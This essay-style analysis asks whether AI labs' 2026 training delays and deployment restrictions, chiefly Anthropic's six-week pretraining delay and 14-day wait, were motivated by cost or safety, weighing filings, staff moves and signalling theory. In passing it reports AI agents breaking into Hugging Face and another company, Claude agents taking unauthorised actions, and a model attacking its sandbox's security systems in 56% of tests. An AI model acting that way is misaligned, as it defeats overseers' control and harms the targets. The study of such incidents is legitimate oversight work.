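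Research also continued during the delay. Profile's *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель*, a Russian news report, cites a footnote in which Amodei says smaller-scale work will recover some, but far from all, of the lost time. This is plausible, since labs do most of their research in smaller experiments and a better-prepared run may need fewer restarts. The six-week delay is to the start of pretraining, so the finished model could be delayed by less.

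Anthropic has also put the general release of new frontier models on hold until it gets better at detecting misuse, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Tech Trenches says the hold covers only some newer models. Either way, the hold mainly affects revenue.

### Slowing down alone

The delay went further than Amodei had promised in September. In the first *We Must Pace the Frontier* essay, published on 12 September, he argued that AI companies had to improve their models' capabilities more slowly because AI was speeding up its own development and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes his hope that slowing down might give alignment research "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability.

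But the only step the essay committed Anthropic to taking alone was admitting outside evaluators. The next steps were limits agreed among companies in democratic countries, which would need help from the US government, and then agreements with authoritarian states. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) pointed out that any actual slowdown depended on others. Mowshowitz likewise read the S-1 as ruling out pacing by Anthropic alone.

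The delay is a limited exception to Amodei's position. He still thinks stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, according to an Associated Press report carried by WSOC-TV. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely.

Anthropic had also already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mostly from the reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference teams, Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. It is now moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. This second group is only about 2% of the roughly 5,300 people Anthropic employed at the end of September, but it must be a larger share of the research staff, and people who can train frontier models are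 scarce.

By Amodei's figures, Anthropic has repaired over 18,000 security flaws in its own systems, though the number of fixes is little indication of how serious the flaws were. It has also built highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and is replacing outside software with its own, which Claude helps to write. This work would take time even for a company with unlimited computing power, and it would be an odd use of a delay meant to save money.

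### The 14-day wait

Anthropic's other new restriction applies directly to recursive self-improvement. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, the company won't use that model in research meant to make future models more capable. Work on alignment, security and safety is exempt. Amodei calls the rule an experiment and wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend.

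He compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. When each new model immediately helps build the next, the loop can speed up before anyone has studied the model properly. Waiting slows the loop and gives people time to look for problems the new model might pass on to its successor.

The length of the wait makes a large difference. Models' time horizons have been doubling about every 3.6 months. If that pace continues, researchers who must use a slightly older model are limited to somewhat shorter tasks:

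| Wait | How much shorter the tasks are |
|---|---|
| 14 days | 9% |
| 60 days | 32% |
| 90 days | 43% |

So Anthropic's own rule can't slow its research much, though it may still be useful, because two weeks is enough to run many tests. The proposed law would slow the company much more, because a 90-day wait would mean its researchers always worked without roughly the last three months of progress.

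Even then, the research would not slow by 43%, because older models would still write most of the code and people would still wait for the same experiments. The effect would depend on how much each new model adds to research, which Cunningham and colleagues found hard to estimate.

Enforcement is a bigger problem than the length. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic decides what counts as safety work, and that the essay doesn't mention anyone who checks which jobs use the new model. Safety work can be hard to distinguish from other work. For example, if a new model found and fixed a fault in the reinforcement learning software that allowed cheating, the fix could make training both safer and more effective.

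### The case against taking the delay at face value

Tech Trenches makes the fullest sceptical case, arguing that outsiders never saw the original November date and won't see pretraining begin, and that Anthropic made the plan, announced the delay and will decide when it ends. A critic in The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* adds that a data centre training a new model looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes.

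The newsletter also finds the timing suspicious, because Anthropic's warnings keep arriving close to its product launches and its efforts to raise money:

| 2026 | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|
| 1 June | Submits a confidential draft of its S-1 |
| 4 June | Publishes *When AI builds itself*, on recursive self-improvement |
| 12 September | Publishes Amodei's first essay on slowing down |
| 22 September | Launches Claude Opus 5.5 |
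| 26 October | Discloses the training delay in its public S-1 |
| 9 November | Launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 |
| 19 November | Begins trading on the Nasdaq stock exchange |
| 30 November | Publishes Amodei's second essay |

Some of these dates look awkward. Anthropic launched a better model 10 days after its chief executive called for slower progress, and the essay about the delay appeared 11 days after the listing. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* notes that Opus 5.5 followed OpenAI's release of Astra, so competition may have affected the launch date.

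But a company with this many launches and financing events will publish almost anything close to one. Tech Trenches concedes that it can't prove anyone planned the timing. If Anthropic had wanted the delay to help sell its shares, publicising it as a safety measure before the sale would also have made more sense. Instead, the company listed the delay among the risks to investors, and Amodei's essay came out after Anthropic had its $81 billion. Its founders and employees still benefit from a high share price, so the essay's later date doesn't entirely remove the motive.

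The launches of Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 are weaker evidence against Anthropic's sincerity than they seem. Both models were on sale or nearly finished before the postponed run was due to start, so delaying pretraining in November could not have kept them off the market. A lab can also worry about its next model while selling its current one. The launches do show that the delay cost Anthropic little revenue in 2026, though any loss will come later, when the next model is late.

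The sceptics also suspect Anthropic of wanting rules that would hurt its rivals. Amodei's proposals include government testing, resident evaluators and the 60-to-90-day wait, all for companies at or near the frontier. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, argues in Freedom Bunker's article that such rules let the established labs keep newcomers out. A company that has just raised $81 billion can afford lawyers and auditors much more easily than one trying to catch up.

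This is a reasonable objection to testing and auditing, which cost about the same whatever a company's size. It is a weaker objection to the wait, because a lab loses more by waiting if its own models do more of its research. METR found that AI was already speeding up Anthropic's research considerably, so a rival that relies mostly on people would lose less than Anthropic.

Anthropic's lobbying gives the sceptics a better argument. In October, Politico published a draft bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. Under the draft, the government could stop a model only by persuading a federal judge that it posed an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. Six weeks later, Amodei publicly called for regulators who could block the training of models without adequate safeguards, a much stronger power than Anthropic had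 privately proposed to lawmakers. This is a good reason to doubt how hard the company will push for a speed limit, but it has no bearing on whether Anthropic postponed the run.

### Reasons to believe it

A false statement in an S-1 can expose a company and its executives to lawsuits and penalties. For this reason, even Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic did delay something. The liability makes it unlikely that Anthropic invented the delay, and somewhat unlikely that it invented the reason. It is weaker evidence that Anthropic disclosed all its motives. Anthropic could truthfully say it delayed a run to protect its weights even if a chip shortage had made the decision easier.

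The delay also puts Anthropic at a competitive disadvantage. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and OpenAI launched new versions of its own models in mid-November. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic presented "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, as its central business plan in the S-1 and warned that it would lose to rivals without it. If Anthropic believes this, it gives up something valuable by postponing its next model.

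Three and a half weeks before the essay, METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. At that pace, a six-week delay would lose about as much progress as Anthropic previously made in twelve weeks, although the continuing small-scale research would save some of it. METR also found no strong diminishing returns. If METR is right, Anthropic had little reason to fear that its next run would disappoint, as Meta's Behemoth did.

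Anthropic has held back models before. TIME's *Inside Anthropic* reports that the company finished training the first Claude in the summer of 2022 and chose to continue safety testing instead of releasing it. About three months later OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and the decision probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. Amodei later said he suspected the decision was right but that this was "not totally clear-cut". Anthropic had about 50 employees then and no public shareholders, so the case is only modest evidence of how it behaves now.

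### Whether money or chips could explain the delay

Anthropic could pay for a large training run. Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* reports $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of June, and a small operating profit in the second quarter. Anthropic spent almost $9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of the year, so its reserves would have covered more than seven years of spending at that rate. Those costs are rising steeply, but the share sale brought in another $81 billion.

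A delay wouldn't save much money either, because Anthropic would still have to pay for the chips it left idle. Mowshowitz quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Anthropic must spend $111 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon and $31 billion with Microsoft "regardless of actual usage".

A shortage of chips explains the delayed training run better than their price does. Vedomosti's *Anthropic идет на биржу* (2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors about a shortage of computing capacity. Chips set aside for pretraining in November could instead serve paying customers, who had just received Fable 5.2. Anthropic was also about to get many more chips. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* quotes the company as expecting SpaceX's AI business to deliver the last of its contracted capacity in December 2026.

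At full capacity, the contract costs about $3.1 billion a month, twice the $1.5 billion a month that Anthropic spent on all its computing and infrastructure in the first half of the year. A run that starts in January could therefore use many more chips than one that started in November. A lab might well prefer to wait six weeks for them, especially if the run will take months.

No source connects the SpaceX deal to the delay, and the dates could easily be a coincidence. Anthropic would also have known the delivery schedule when it chose November, unless the schedule slipped. An analyst in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* distinguishes contracted capacity from capacity that is "actually powered, permitted and online", and delays between the two are common. If the chips did arrive late, Anthropic could have needed the delay both to get enough computing capacity and to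 finish its security work, and would have had to wait for both.

The delay may also have a technical reason. Mathur reports that Anthropic is improving its pretraining data and reinforcement learning environments to make its models better aligned. Better data can also make models more capable, so a lab unhappy with its data might delay a run even if it didn't care about alignment. The published evidence can't separate these motives, but it best supports the one Anthropic stated. The company named theft of the weights in a legally risky document, then described security work and staff moves consistent with that concern.

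### The share price

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% to $106.45 on the day of the essay. That rise is not enough to conclude that the delay was good marketing, or that investors didn't think it would cost much.

Anthropic had disclosed the delay to investors five weeks before the essay, which added the exact dates, the 14-day rule, the movement of staff and the proposals for legislation. Investors who bought because of the essay might have admired the company's caution, hoped that regulation would hold back its competitors, or been relieved that the delay was only six weeks.

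Funds that track MSCI's global stock indexes had to buy Anthropic shares that day regardless of the essay, because MSCI was adding the company to those indexes at the close of trading. Tech Trenches reports that the shares had risen about 7% that morning, so more than half of the day's gain came later. That timing is consistent with index funds buying before the close, although other investors could have produced the same pattern.

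Anthropic's share price was also volatile before the essay appeared. Profile reports that Anthropic sold its shares at $83, that they rose by more than a third on the first day, and that they had fallen to $73.85 by 25 November. At the last close before the essay they were at about $91.90, a gain of 24% in a few days. That gain was larger than the one on 30 November, and it came with no new announcement about the training delay.

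### From a bar on training to a conditional promise

Nothing in Anthropic's current safety policy clearly required the delay, though earlier versions might have. In September 2023 the company published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules for catastrophic risks. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* describes the policy's central promise as a pause in development if Anthropic's models outpaced its ability to keep them safe. The October 2024 version kept a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

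Critics had already noticed smaller retreats. itbb's *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* recounts that SaferAI, which grades developers' risk management, cut Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9 after Anthropic revised its policy in 2024 and replaced some numerical limits with looser descriptions. In May 2025, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company had released Claude Opus 4 without defining the next level of risk in the detail it had promised in 2023. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated.

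Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the firm bar. It separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from safety standards that it recommends to the whole industry but can't commit to alone. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research on the best models. The argument is serious, but it would excuse almost any decision to continue as long as one reckless competitor remained.

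Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both of which involve "highly capable" models:

| Situation | Promise |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay as needed until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can argue convincingly that catastrophic risk is contained | Delay as needed until Anthropic's own protections are at least as good |

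A revision in April added that the company might also pause in other circumstances, and would "strongly consider" it.

A model counts as highly capable if it crosses the policy's threshold for automated AI research. This happens if Anthropic's models can replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also happens if Anthropic can "observe or expect" AI progress twice as fast as it would be without significant help from AI, and automation is plausibly a major cause. At that rate, two years of progress would take one year, so if computing and algorithms together would normally give a 9-fold gain in a year, they would give an 81-fold gain instead.

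On 10 November, in an amendment to its S-1, Anthropic announced that it had met this threshold. It based the decision on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. This is consistent with METR's central estimates, which imply that AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress by about two-thirds, close to but short of the required doubling.

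The announcement makes it harder to argue that Anthropic postponed its next run because research had stopped paying off. The company expected AI to speed up its progress further, and said so in a document that exposes it to lawsuits if it misleads investors. Anthropic also had a commercial motive to say this, since investors like to hear about fast progress. But it made the statement only 15 days after disclosing the training delay, and hiding falling returns from people about to buy shares would have been a serious omission.

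Crossing the threshold also gives the security work a clearer purpose. For models this capable, the policy recommends that developers protect the weights against even the strongest states. Anthropic's plan includes ambitious security research and complete logs of its critical development work. The company published these aims in the spring, long before it had to explain the delay to investors.

Even so, neither promise to delay seems to apply. Anthropic can hardly have clear evidence that no competitor is close, because Logan Kilpatrick of Google said in September that Google was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement". It also can't have strong evidence that all its competitors have contained the risk, given OpenAI's repeated security failures. So the delay appears to be voluntary, and Anthropic can start the run in January without breaking its policy, whether or not the security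 work is finished.

The threshold does create one firm duty. If Anthropic's next risk report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out important information, at least one outside reviewer must receive a nearly complete copy and publish an assessment of it.

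## Which signs separate a cost-driven slowdown from a safety-driven one

Cost and safety concerns can cause the same delay, but a lab slowing down to cut costs should use its chips, money and staff differently from one slowing down for safety. Outsiders can partly observe seven signs of this difference. Based on these signs, OpenAI clearly withdrew GPT-4.5 because of cost. Safety is the more likely reason for the slowdowns of 2026, but this is less certain because most of the evidence comes from the companies themselves.

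"Unknown" in this table means that public evidence doesn't settle the point:

| Sign | GPT-4.5 | Behemoth | OpenAI's 2026 pause | Mythos restriction | Anthropic's delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use of freed chips | Unknown | Unknown | Mostly other models in August; otherwise unknown | Unknown | Some smaller research; otherwise unknown |
| Spending plans | Rose | Rose | Larger clusters planned | Rose | Earlier commitments stand; new plans unknown |
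| Conditions for resuming | None | None | Better safeguards, no published threshold | Unknown | Better safeguards, no published threshold |
| Internal use | Unknown | Helped train smaller models | Restricted | Continued | Full use of one advanced model delayed |
| Staff | Unknown | New lab to build better models | More safety work | Unknown | Over 100 more people moving to safety work |
| Rivals | Most also favoured smaller models | Most also favoured smaller models | Anthropic paused some training | OpenAI limited Astra's release five months later | Kept releasing models; pace of training unknown |
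| What came before | Shortage of chips | Poor test results | Break-in and weak sales | Jump in hacking ability, shortage of chips | No specific incident, according to Amodei |

### Chips and spending

A lab that finds a run too expensive can use the chips for cheaper runs or for serving customers. So can a lab that stops a run for safety, if the restriction doesn't cover that work, though it will probably also use some chips to test safeguards.

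When OpenAI restricted Astra in August 2026, other models took up about 85% of the freed chips. OpenAI concludes that compute "remains valuable and flexible". This is good evidence that AI research in general was still worth paying for, but reusing the chips doesn't show that a cancelled run was worth its cost. Suppose a run would use $500 million of chip time and bring $300 million in benefits, while small experiments on the same chips would bring $600 million. A lab that cared only about money would cancel the run and still keep every chip busy.

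The Next Web treats the 85% as a measure of how much a safety restriction achieves inside a company that wants it to work. By that measure, the restriction barely slowed training overall, even if it made work on Astra much safer.

A lab that expects poor returns should order fewer chips, while a lab waiting for safeguards will still need them later. Rising orders are therefore evidence that a lab isn't cutting back overall, but they aren't evidence against cost as its reason for dropping a particular model. OpenAI and Meta both increased their spending after they pulled back GPT-4.5 and Behemoth, the two cases in which cost or performance is the best explanation.

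Falling orders would be more informative, but long-term commitments like Anthropic's to its cloud suppliers mean that they might appear years late.

### Conditions for resuming

A safety-driven delay should end when the safeguards are ready, and a cost-driven one when chips get cheaper or the lab finds a better method. A company's stated condition is most convincing if the company published it before it had any reason to want a delay. OpenAI partly did this for Astra in its 2023 framework, which committed the company to slow down if a model reached a certain level of danger.

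Anthropic's current policy avoids "tying [ourselves] to the mast", according to a board member quoted by Semafor. That flexibility may lead to better decisions, but it also makes it harder to tell why the company made them.

Neither company published a threshold for starting the run it had postponed, although OpenAI had a test that could have provided one. The test gave models extremely hard hacking tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, attempted such attacks in 56% of tests and Astra in none. If OpenAI had promised in mid-August to hold the large run until its models passed such a test, outsiders would have known what it was waiting for. OpenAI published the test results on 1 September, four days after restarting the run.

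A company short of money or chips can also announce a safety condition for moving ahead. If it alone judges when the condition is met, it can wait to say so until it has the money or chips.

### Internal use

Restricting internal use is one of the better signs of a safety motive because a lab gives up a lot by doing it, and a lab that only wanted to look careful would probably find a way to give up less. When OpenAI asked its researchers what they would trade to keep their best coding agents for three months, the median answers were 30% of their team's compute and, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount.

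After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI stopped using frontier models in its research clusters for work that could execute code or use tools with internet access. UA.News' *US company Anthropic delays AI model training by six weeks* reports that Anthropic has delayed the full internal deployment of an advanced model to test it further and improve monitoring.

A lab restricting internal use to save money would probably limit spending on all expensive models, but OpenAI singled out particular models and kinds of work. Saving money is still a possible motive, because by October the median OpenAI researcher was using $2,400 of computing a day at list prices, roughly four times as much as in mid-August.

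A lab's continued internal use of an unreleased model is harder to interpret. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* relays a SemiAnalysis report that Anthropic finished training Claude 3.5 Opus in 2024 but, instead of releasing it, used it to improve the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic charged $75 per million output tokens for its previous Opus model and $15 for Sonnet, so it had little reason to sell a large model if a small one could learn most of its abilities.

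Anthropic kept using Mythos internally while withholding it from the public. It could have done so because the model was too expensive to sell or because it feared that customers would misuse it. Restrictions on internal use can be a sign that a lab fears losing control of a model, but their absence doesn't rule out a fear of misuse.

### Staff moves

A lab that is short of money would probably cut staff or move them to products that sell. Anthropic instead moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy teams after its agents took unauthorised actions, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Product teams stopped developing new features, and each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before returning to its old work.

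The time people at OpenAI spent on safety and alignment research rose 77% between January and September. The growth started before the break-in, sped up afterwards, and came partly from new hires.

A lab gives up little by moving researchers to safety work if it has already postponed the run they were meant to work on. It could therefore delay a run to save money and still give its researchers useful security work. Anthropic also moved product engineers, which is stronger evidence of a safety motive because it meant giving up features that might have brought in revenue.

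### Rivals and timing

If chips are scarce or larger models disappoint, several labs should slow at about the same time, while a security failure at one lab gives that lab the strongest reason to stop. Understanding AI found that, as of December 2024, Anthropic and Google had released strong small and mid-sized models but no new large ones. This pattern suggested a common cause and fitted press reports of disappointing training runs at all three leading labs.

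OpenAI and Anthropic differed less than their statements in August 2026 suggested. OpenAI seemed to be the only lab slowing down that month. Days before OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic said that its own most capable models wouldn't need one if the safeguards in its 186-page report were in place, according to Axios. But on 1 September Anthropic disclosed that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks after its July incidents.

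Labs can also respond differently to the same danger. Meta disclosed in early August that one of its models had broken into another company, but later that month a PYMNTS headline, *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*, contrasted Meta's pace with OpenAI's. This difference may reflect how cautious each company is, and isn't evidence that OpenAI paused to save money.

If labs agreed to slow down together for safety, the slowdown would look like a response to shared costs. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) proposes coordination partly because it would give labs time for alignment work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". But agreeing in public is much easier than slowing down. On the day of Amodei's second essay, OpenAI said it would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it but, as Tech Trenches points out, gave no threshold or timeline.

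A delay that follows a break-in is more likely to be about safety than one that follows bad sales, but break-ins were so common in 2026 that a delay for almost any reason could have followed one. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists incidents that came to light on 21 July, 30 July, 5 August, 18 September and 28 September. Of the 70 days from the first date to the last, 48 were within three weeks after a disclosure, so a pause announced on a random day in that period would have had a 69% chance of seeming to respond to an incident.

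A direct link between the fault and the restriction is better evidence of a safety motive than the restriction's date. In July, for example, OpenAI shut down the service that ran code during training. A shortage of money would not have led it to choose that service.

The date of an announcement can also be misleading if the decision came much earlier. Anthropic disclosed the training delay in October, before its shares were on the market. Its market value reached $2 trillion on its first day of trading and later fell to about $1.3 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Someone who first heard of the delay from Amodei's November essay might wrongly blame that fall.

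### Combining the signs

Bayes' rule can combine signs. It multiplies the initial odds that a delay is for safety by how many times as often a sign appears in safety-driven delays as in cost-driven ones. The example below uses invented numbers and assumes that every delay has only one motive.

Suppose a delay is equally likely to be driven by safety or cost. If labs move staff to safety work in 80% of safety-driven delays and 40% of cost-driven ones, seeing this sign doubles the odds that safety is the cause. If they restrict internal use in 60% of safety-driven delays and 20% of cost-driven ones, seeing that sign triples the odds. If the two signs are independent within each kind of delay, seeing both raises the odds to 6 to 1, a probability of 86%.

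But the signs probably aren't independent, because a lab that restricts internal use needs people to build the new controls. Suppose that among labs that restrict internal use, 90% of those with a safety motive also move staff, and so do 75% of those with a cost motive. The staff move then multiplies the odds of a safety motive by only 1.2, and the final probability falls to 78%.

Labs may also show a sign just to look responsible. If the signs are again independent, and half of the labs that wouldn't otherwise show a given sign do so for this reason, staff moves appear in 90% of safety-driven delays and 70% of cost-driven ones, and internal restrictions appear in 80% and 60%. The same two observations then give only a 63% probability that the delay is safety-driven.

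| Assumption | Staff moves multiply odds by | Internal restrictions multiply odds by | Final odds | Probability of safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent signs | 2 | 3 | 6 to 1 | 86% |
| Correlated signs | 1.2 | 3 | 3.6 to 1 | 78% |
| Independent signs, often for show | 1.29 | 1.33 | 1.7 to 1 | 63% |
| Often for show, and staff moves add nothing new | 1 | 1.33 | 1.3 to 1 | 57% |

Anthropic and OpenAI have reasons to look careful. Fortune (2026) wrote in September that both were preparing to sell shares and appeared to be competing to show the most concern for safety without slowing so much that they lost customers.

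A reputation for safety also helps with hiring. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and that other companies then almost always take more interest in that practice. This may well make the industry safer, but it also means that a company can gain from a safety measure it adopted for other reasons.

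### How falling returns make caution cheaper

Competition usually discourages caution. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* gives the example of Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max under pressure to catch up with Airbus. Labs under similar pressure are more likely to pause when returns are falling, because they have less to lose.

Suppose a lab's next model would bring in $700 million a month more than its current one and cost $300 million a month more to run. Delaying training by six weeks for security work would cost the lab $600 million. The lab expects that work to prevent $200 million in losses, so it doesn't wait. If returns fell and the next model would bring in only $400 million a month more, the same delay would cost $150 million, and the lab would wait because the security work is expected to save more than that.

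| Situation | Extra revenue per month | Extra running costs per month | Cost of waiting six weeks | Benefit of waiting | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong returns | $700m | $300m | $600m | $200m | Start |
| Falling returns | $400m | $300m | $150m | $200m | Wait |
| Falling returns, free computing | $400m | $0 | $600m | $200m | Start |
| Falling returns, safeguards ready | $400m | $300m | $150m | $0 | Start |

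The danger is the same in the first two rows, but the lab acts on it only after returns have fallen. The delay depends on both cost and safety, since either free computing or finished safeguards would end it. The lab could truthfully tell the public that it was waiting for better security, and tell its investors that waiting cost very little.

Anthropic's delay may have slowed AI progress only slightly. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because other research continues. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. If Anthropic instead kept its 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid AI progress, the full automation of AI research would arrive about two weeks later.

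This is consistent with Amodei's description of six weeks as "very substantial in a race", because Lifland estimates when AI becomes dangerous, while Amodei is concerned with Anthropic's position against its competitors. A lab can lose many customers during a six-week delay that barely changes when the industry reaches dangerous capabilities.

There is little evidence that diminishing returns reduced what Anthropic lost by delaying. METR found no strong diminishing returns at the company, and a lab loses more by waiting when progress is fast. But fast progress also makes it more dangerous to go ahead with weak safeguards, so a lab might reasonably become more cautious even as it loses more by waiting.

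### The clearest and least clear cases

GPT-4.5 is the clearest case of a cost-driven slowdown, because OpenAI was already selling the model when a cheaper one replaced it. OpenAI has since published its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text after pretraining. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* notes that GPT-4.5 scored about as well as GPT-5.5, which came out more than a year later. The comparison is rough, because changes in how models divide up text can affect the scores. But it suggests that pretraining GPT-4.5 produced a real gain, which OpenAI gave up because the model was too expensive to serve.

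The evidence for a safety motive is fairly strong for OpenAI's July and August restrictions but weaker for the large run it held back. The table lists more unknowns for the Mythos restriction, but Epoch AI's outside review supports Anthropic's stated reason, which was a jump in the model's hacking ability.

Anthropic's training delay is the hardest to classify. It followed no specific incident, and the company has published neither chip figures nor a threshold for starting the run. The staff moves and the delayed internal deployment point to safety, but both may come from a single decision, and Anthropic chose to publicise them. Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* observes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own interests, and sometimes has no real choice, in ways that aren't obvious. A late chip delivery could have forced this delay.

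Safety is still the likelier explanation, given Anthropic's cash reserves and the legal risk of misstating its reason to investors.

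## Why motives stay hidden and what outside access would change

Most of what outsiders know about the slowdowns of 2026 comes from the companies that slowed down. Outside evaluators have started working with Anthropic and OpenAI and could check much of it, although OpenAI has given them far less access than its chief executive promised. Even complete access would leave some doubt about motives, because a claim about a company's motive is partly a claim about what it would have done in different circumstances.

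### Why outsiders can't see the reasons

A delay can only be measured against a planned date, which labs rarely publish. Large technical projects often run late, so a lab that hoped to start one in November but was always likely to start in January can present the slip as caution. A lab that did stop for safety has no public schedule to prove it. In early October, OpenAI scrapped its planned launch of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra and cited safety concerns, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*. Customers had no way to check whether the model had otherwise been ready to sell.

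People at the same company also have different reasons for supporting a delay. Jasmine Wang, then a researcher at OpenAI, guessed that the 1,386 people who had signed a petition for the US government to pace AI development made up 8–10% of all employees at frontier labs, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. Colleagues who didn't sign might still support a particular delay for other reasons.

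Suppose five executives vote on whether to delay a training run. Two want better security, one wants to wait for cheaper chips, and two want to start. The delay passes three to two. Most of its supporters wanted better security, but it would have failed without the one who wanted cheaper chips. All five could describe the meeting honestly and still disagree about why the company waited.

Companies describe the same delay differently to different audiences, and each description can be accurate but omit the most important reason. Anthropic presented its training delay to investors as a risk and to the public, including future recruits, as a safety measure. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic also wrote a safety framework for regulators, separate from its own Responsible Scaling Policy, to comply with SB 53, California's law on frontier AI.

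The details that would settle the question are often the ones competitors most want. They can learn the size of a lab's next model from its chip schedule, and what to avoid from an explanation of why a training run disappointed. A person familiar with past reviews told Reuters (*Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*) that labs and evaluators argue over this kind of information because it can be both a trade secret and evidence about a model's risks. Anthropic heavily redacted METR's report as a result. Readers can infer little about a lab's honesty from such redactions, since a dishonest lab and an honest one would both want to make them.

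### Statements that would be expensive to fake

Economists can use signalling theory to judge which statements deserve belief. Michael Spence developed the theory in 1973 to explain why employers value degrees. In this theory, an action is informative if anyone faking it would lose more than they gained. In Spence's model, able people find studying easier, so a degree can reveal ability even if the course teaches nothing useful.

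Suppose a lab delayed a run to save money and would gain $200 million in goodwill by giving safety as the reason. With invented figures, its choice depends on where it makes the claim and how far the claim departs from the truth:

| Claim | Chance of getting caught | Penalty | Expected cost | Worth making? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False reason in a blog post | 5% | $500 million | $25 million | Yes |
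| False reason in a securities filing | 5% | $10 billion | $500 million | No |
| True but incomplete reason in a securities filing | 1% | $1 billion | $10 million | Yes |

A filing therefore deters a lab from inventing a reason much more than from leaving one out. Lawyers also tend to list every risk they can think of, because investors sue over the ones a company omits, so listing a delay as a risk factor doesn't show that the company expected it to hurt. Filings and blog posts differ less for a listed company, because shareholders can also sue over a misleading blog post that affects the share price.

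Promises made in advance should be more convincing, since the company doesn't yet know whether it will want an excuse, but they constrain it little if it can change them before they apply. When Anthropic dropped its 2023 commitment to define the next level of risk ahead of time, its main list of policy changes didn't include the removal. Obsolete found the removal discussed only in a marked-up PDF linked from the same page.

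Giving up revenue looks like the strongest signal, and Amodei writes that Anthropic has done so "at many points". But outsiders can see how long a delay lasts, not how much revenue it costs. Waiting costs much less once returns have fallen, as in the previous section's example, so a lab whose next model looks disappointing can gain a reputation for restraint while giving up less revenue. Only people who know how good the model would have been can tell how much the lab gave up.

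President Trump has used a version of the signalling argument against the labs. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that after Amodei's September essay, Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". If the rules would ruin the labs, asking for them would be very good evidence of sincerity. But judging by the mild bill that Anthropic circulated in private, the rules probably wouldn't ruin them.

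Individuals can also send costly signals. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 after losing confidence that it would behave responsibly, said he had given up equity to stay free to criticise the company. That is strong evidence that he was sincere, but weaker evidence that he was right about OpenAI.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

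Employees know more about a delay than any filing contains, so they could in principle tell outsiders what happened. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Balesni had been working with other companies on ways to keep AI reasoning open to monitoring.

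OpenAI says the three researchers broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a 9 October statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it described a breach "beyond what's outlined in the letter they published" and denied that the firings had anything to do with raising safety concerns. OpenAI gave no details and said it generally keeps employment matters private.

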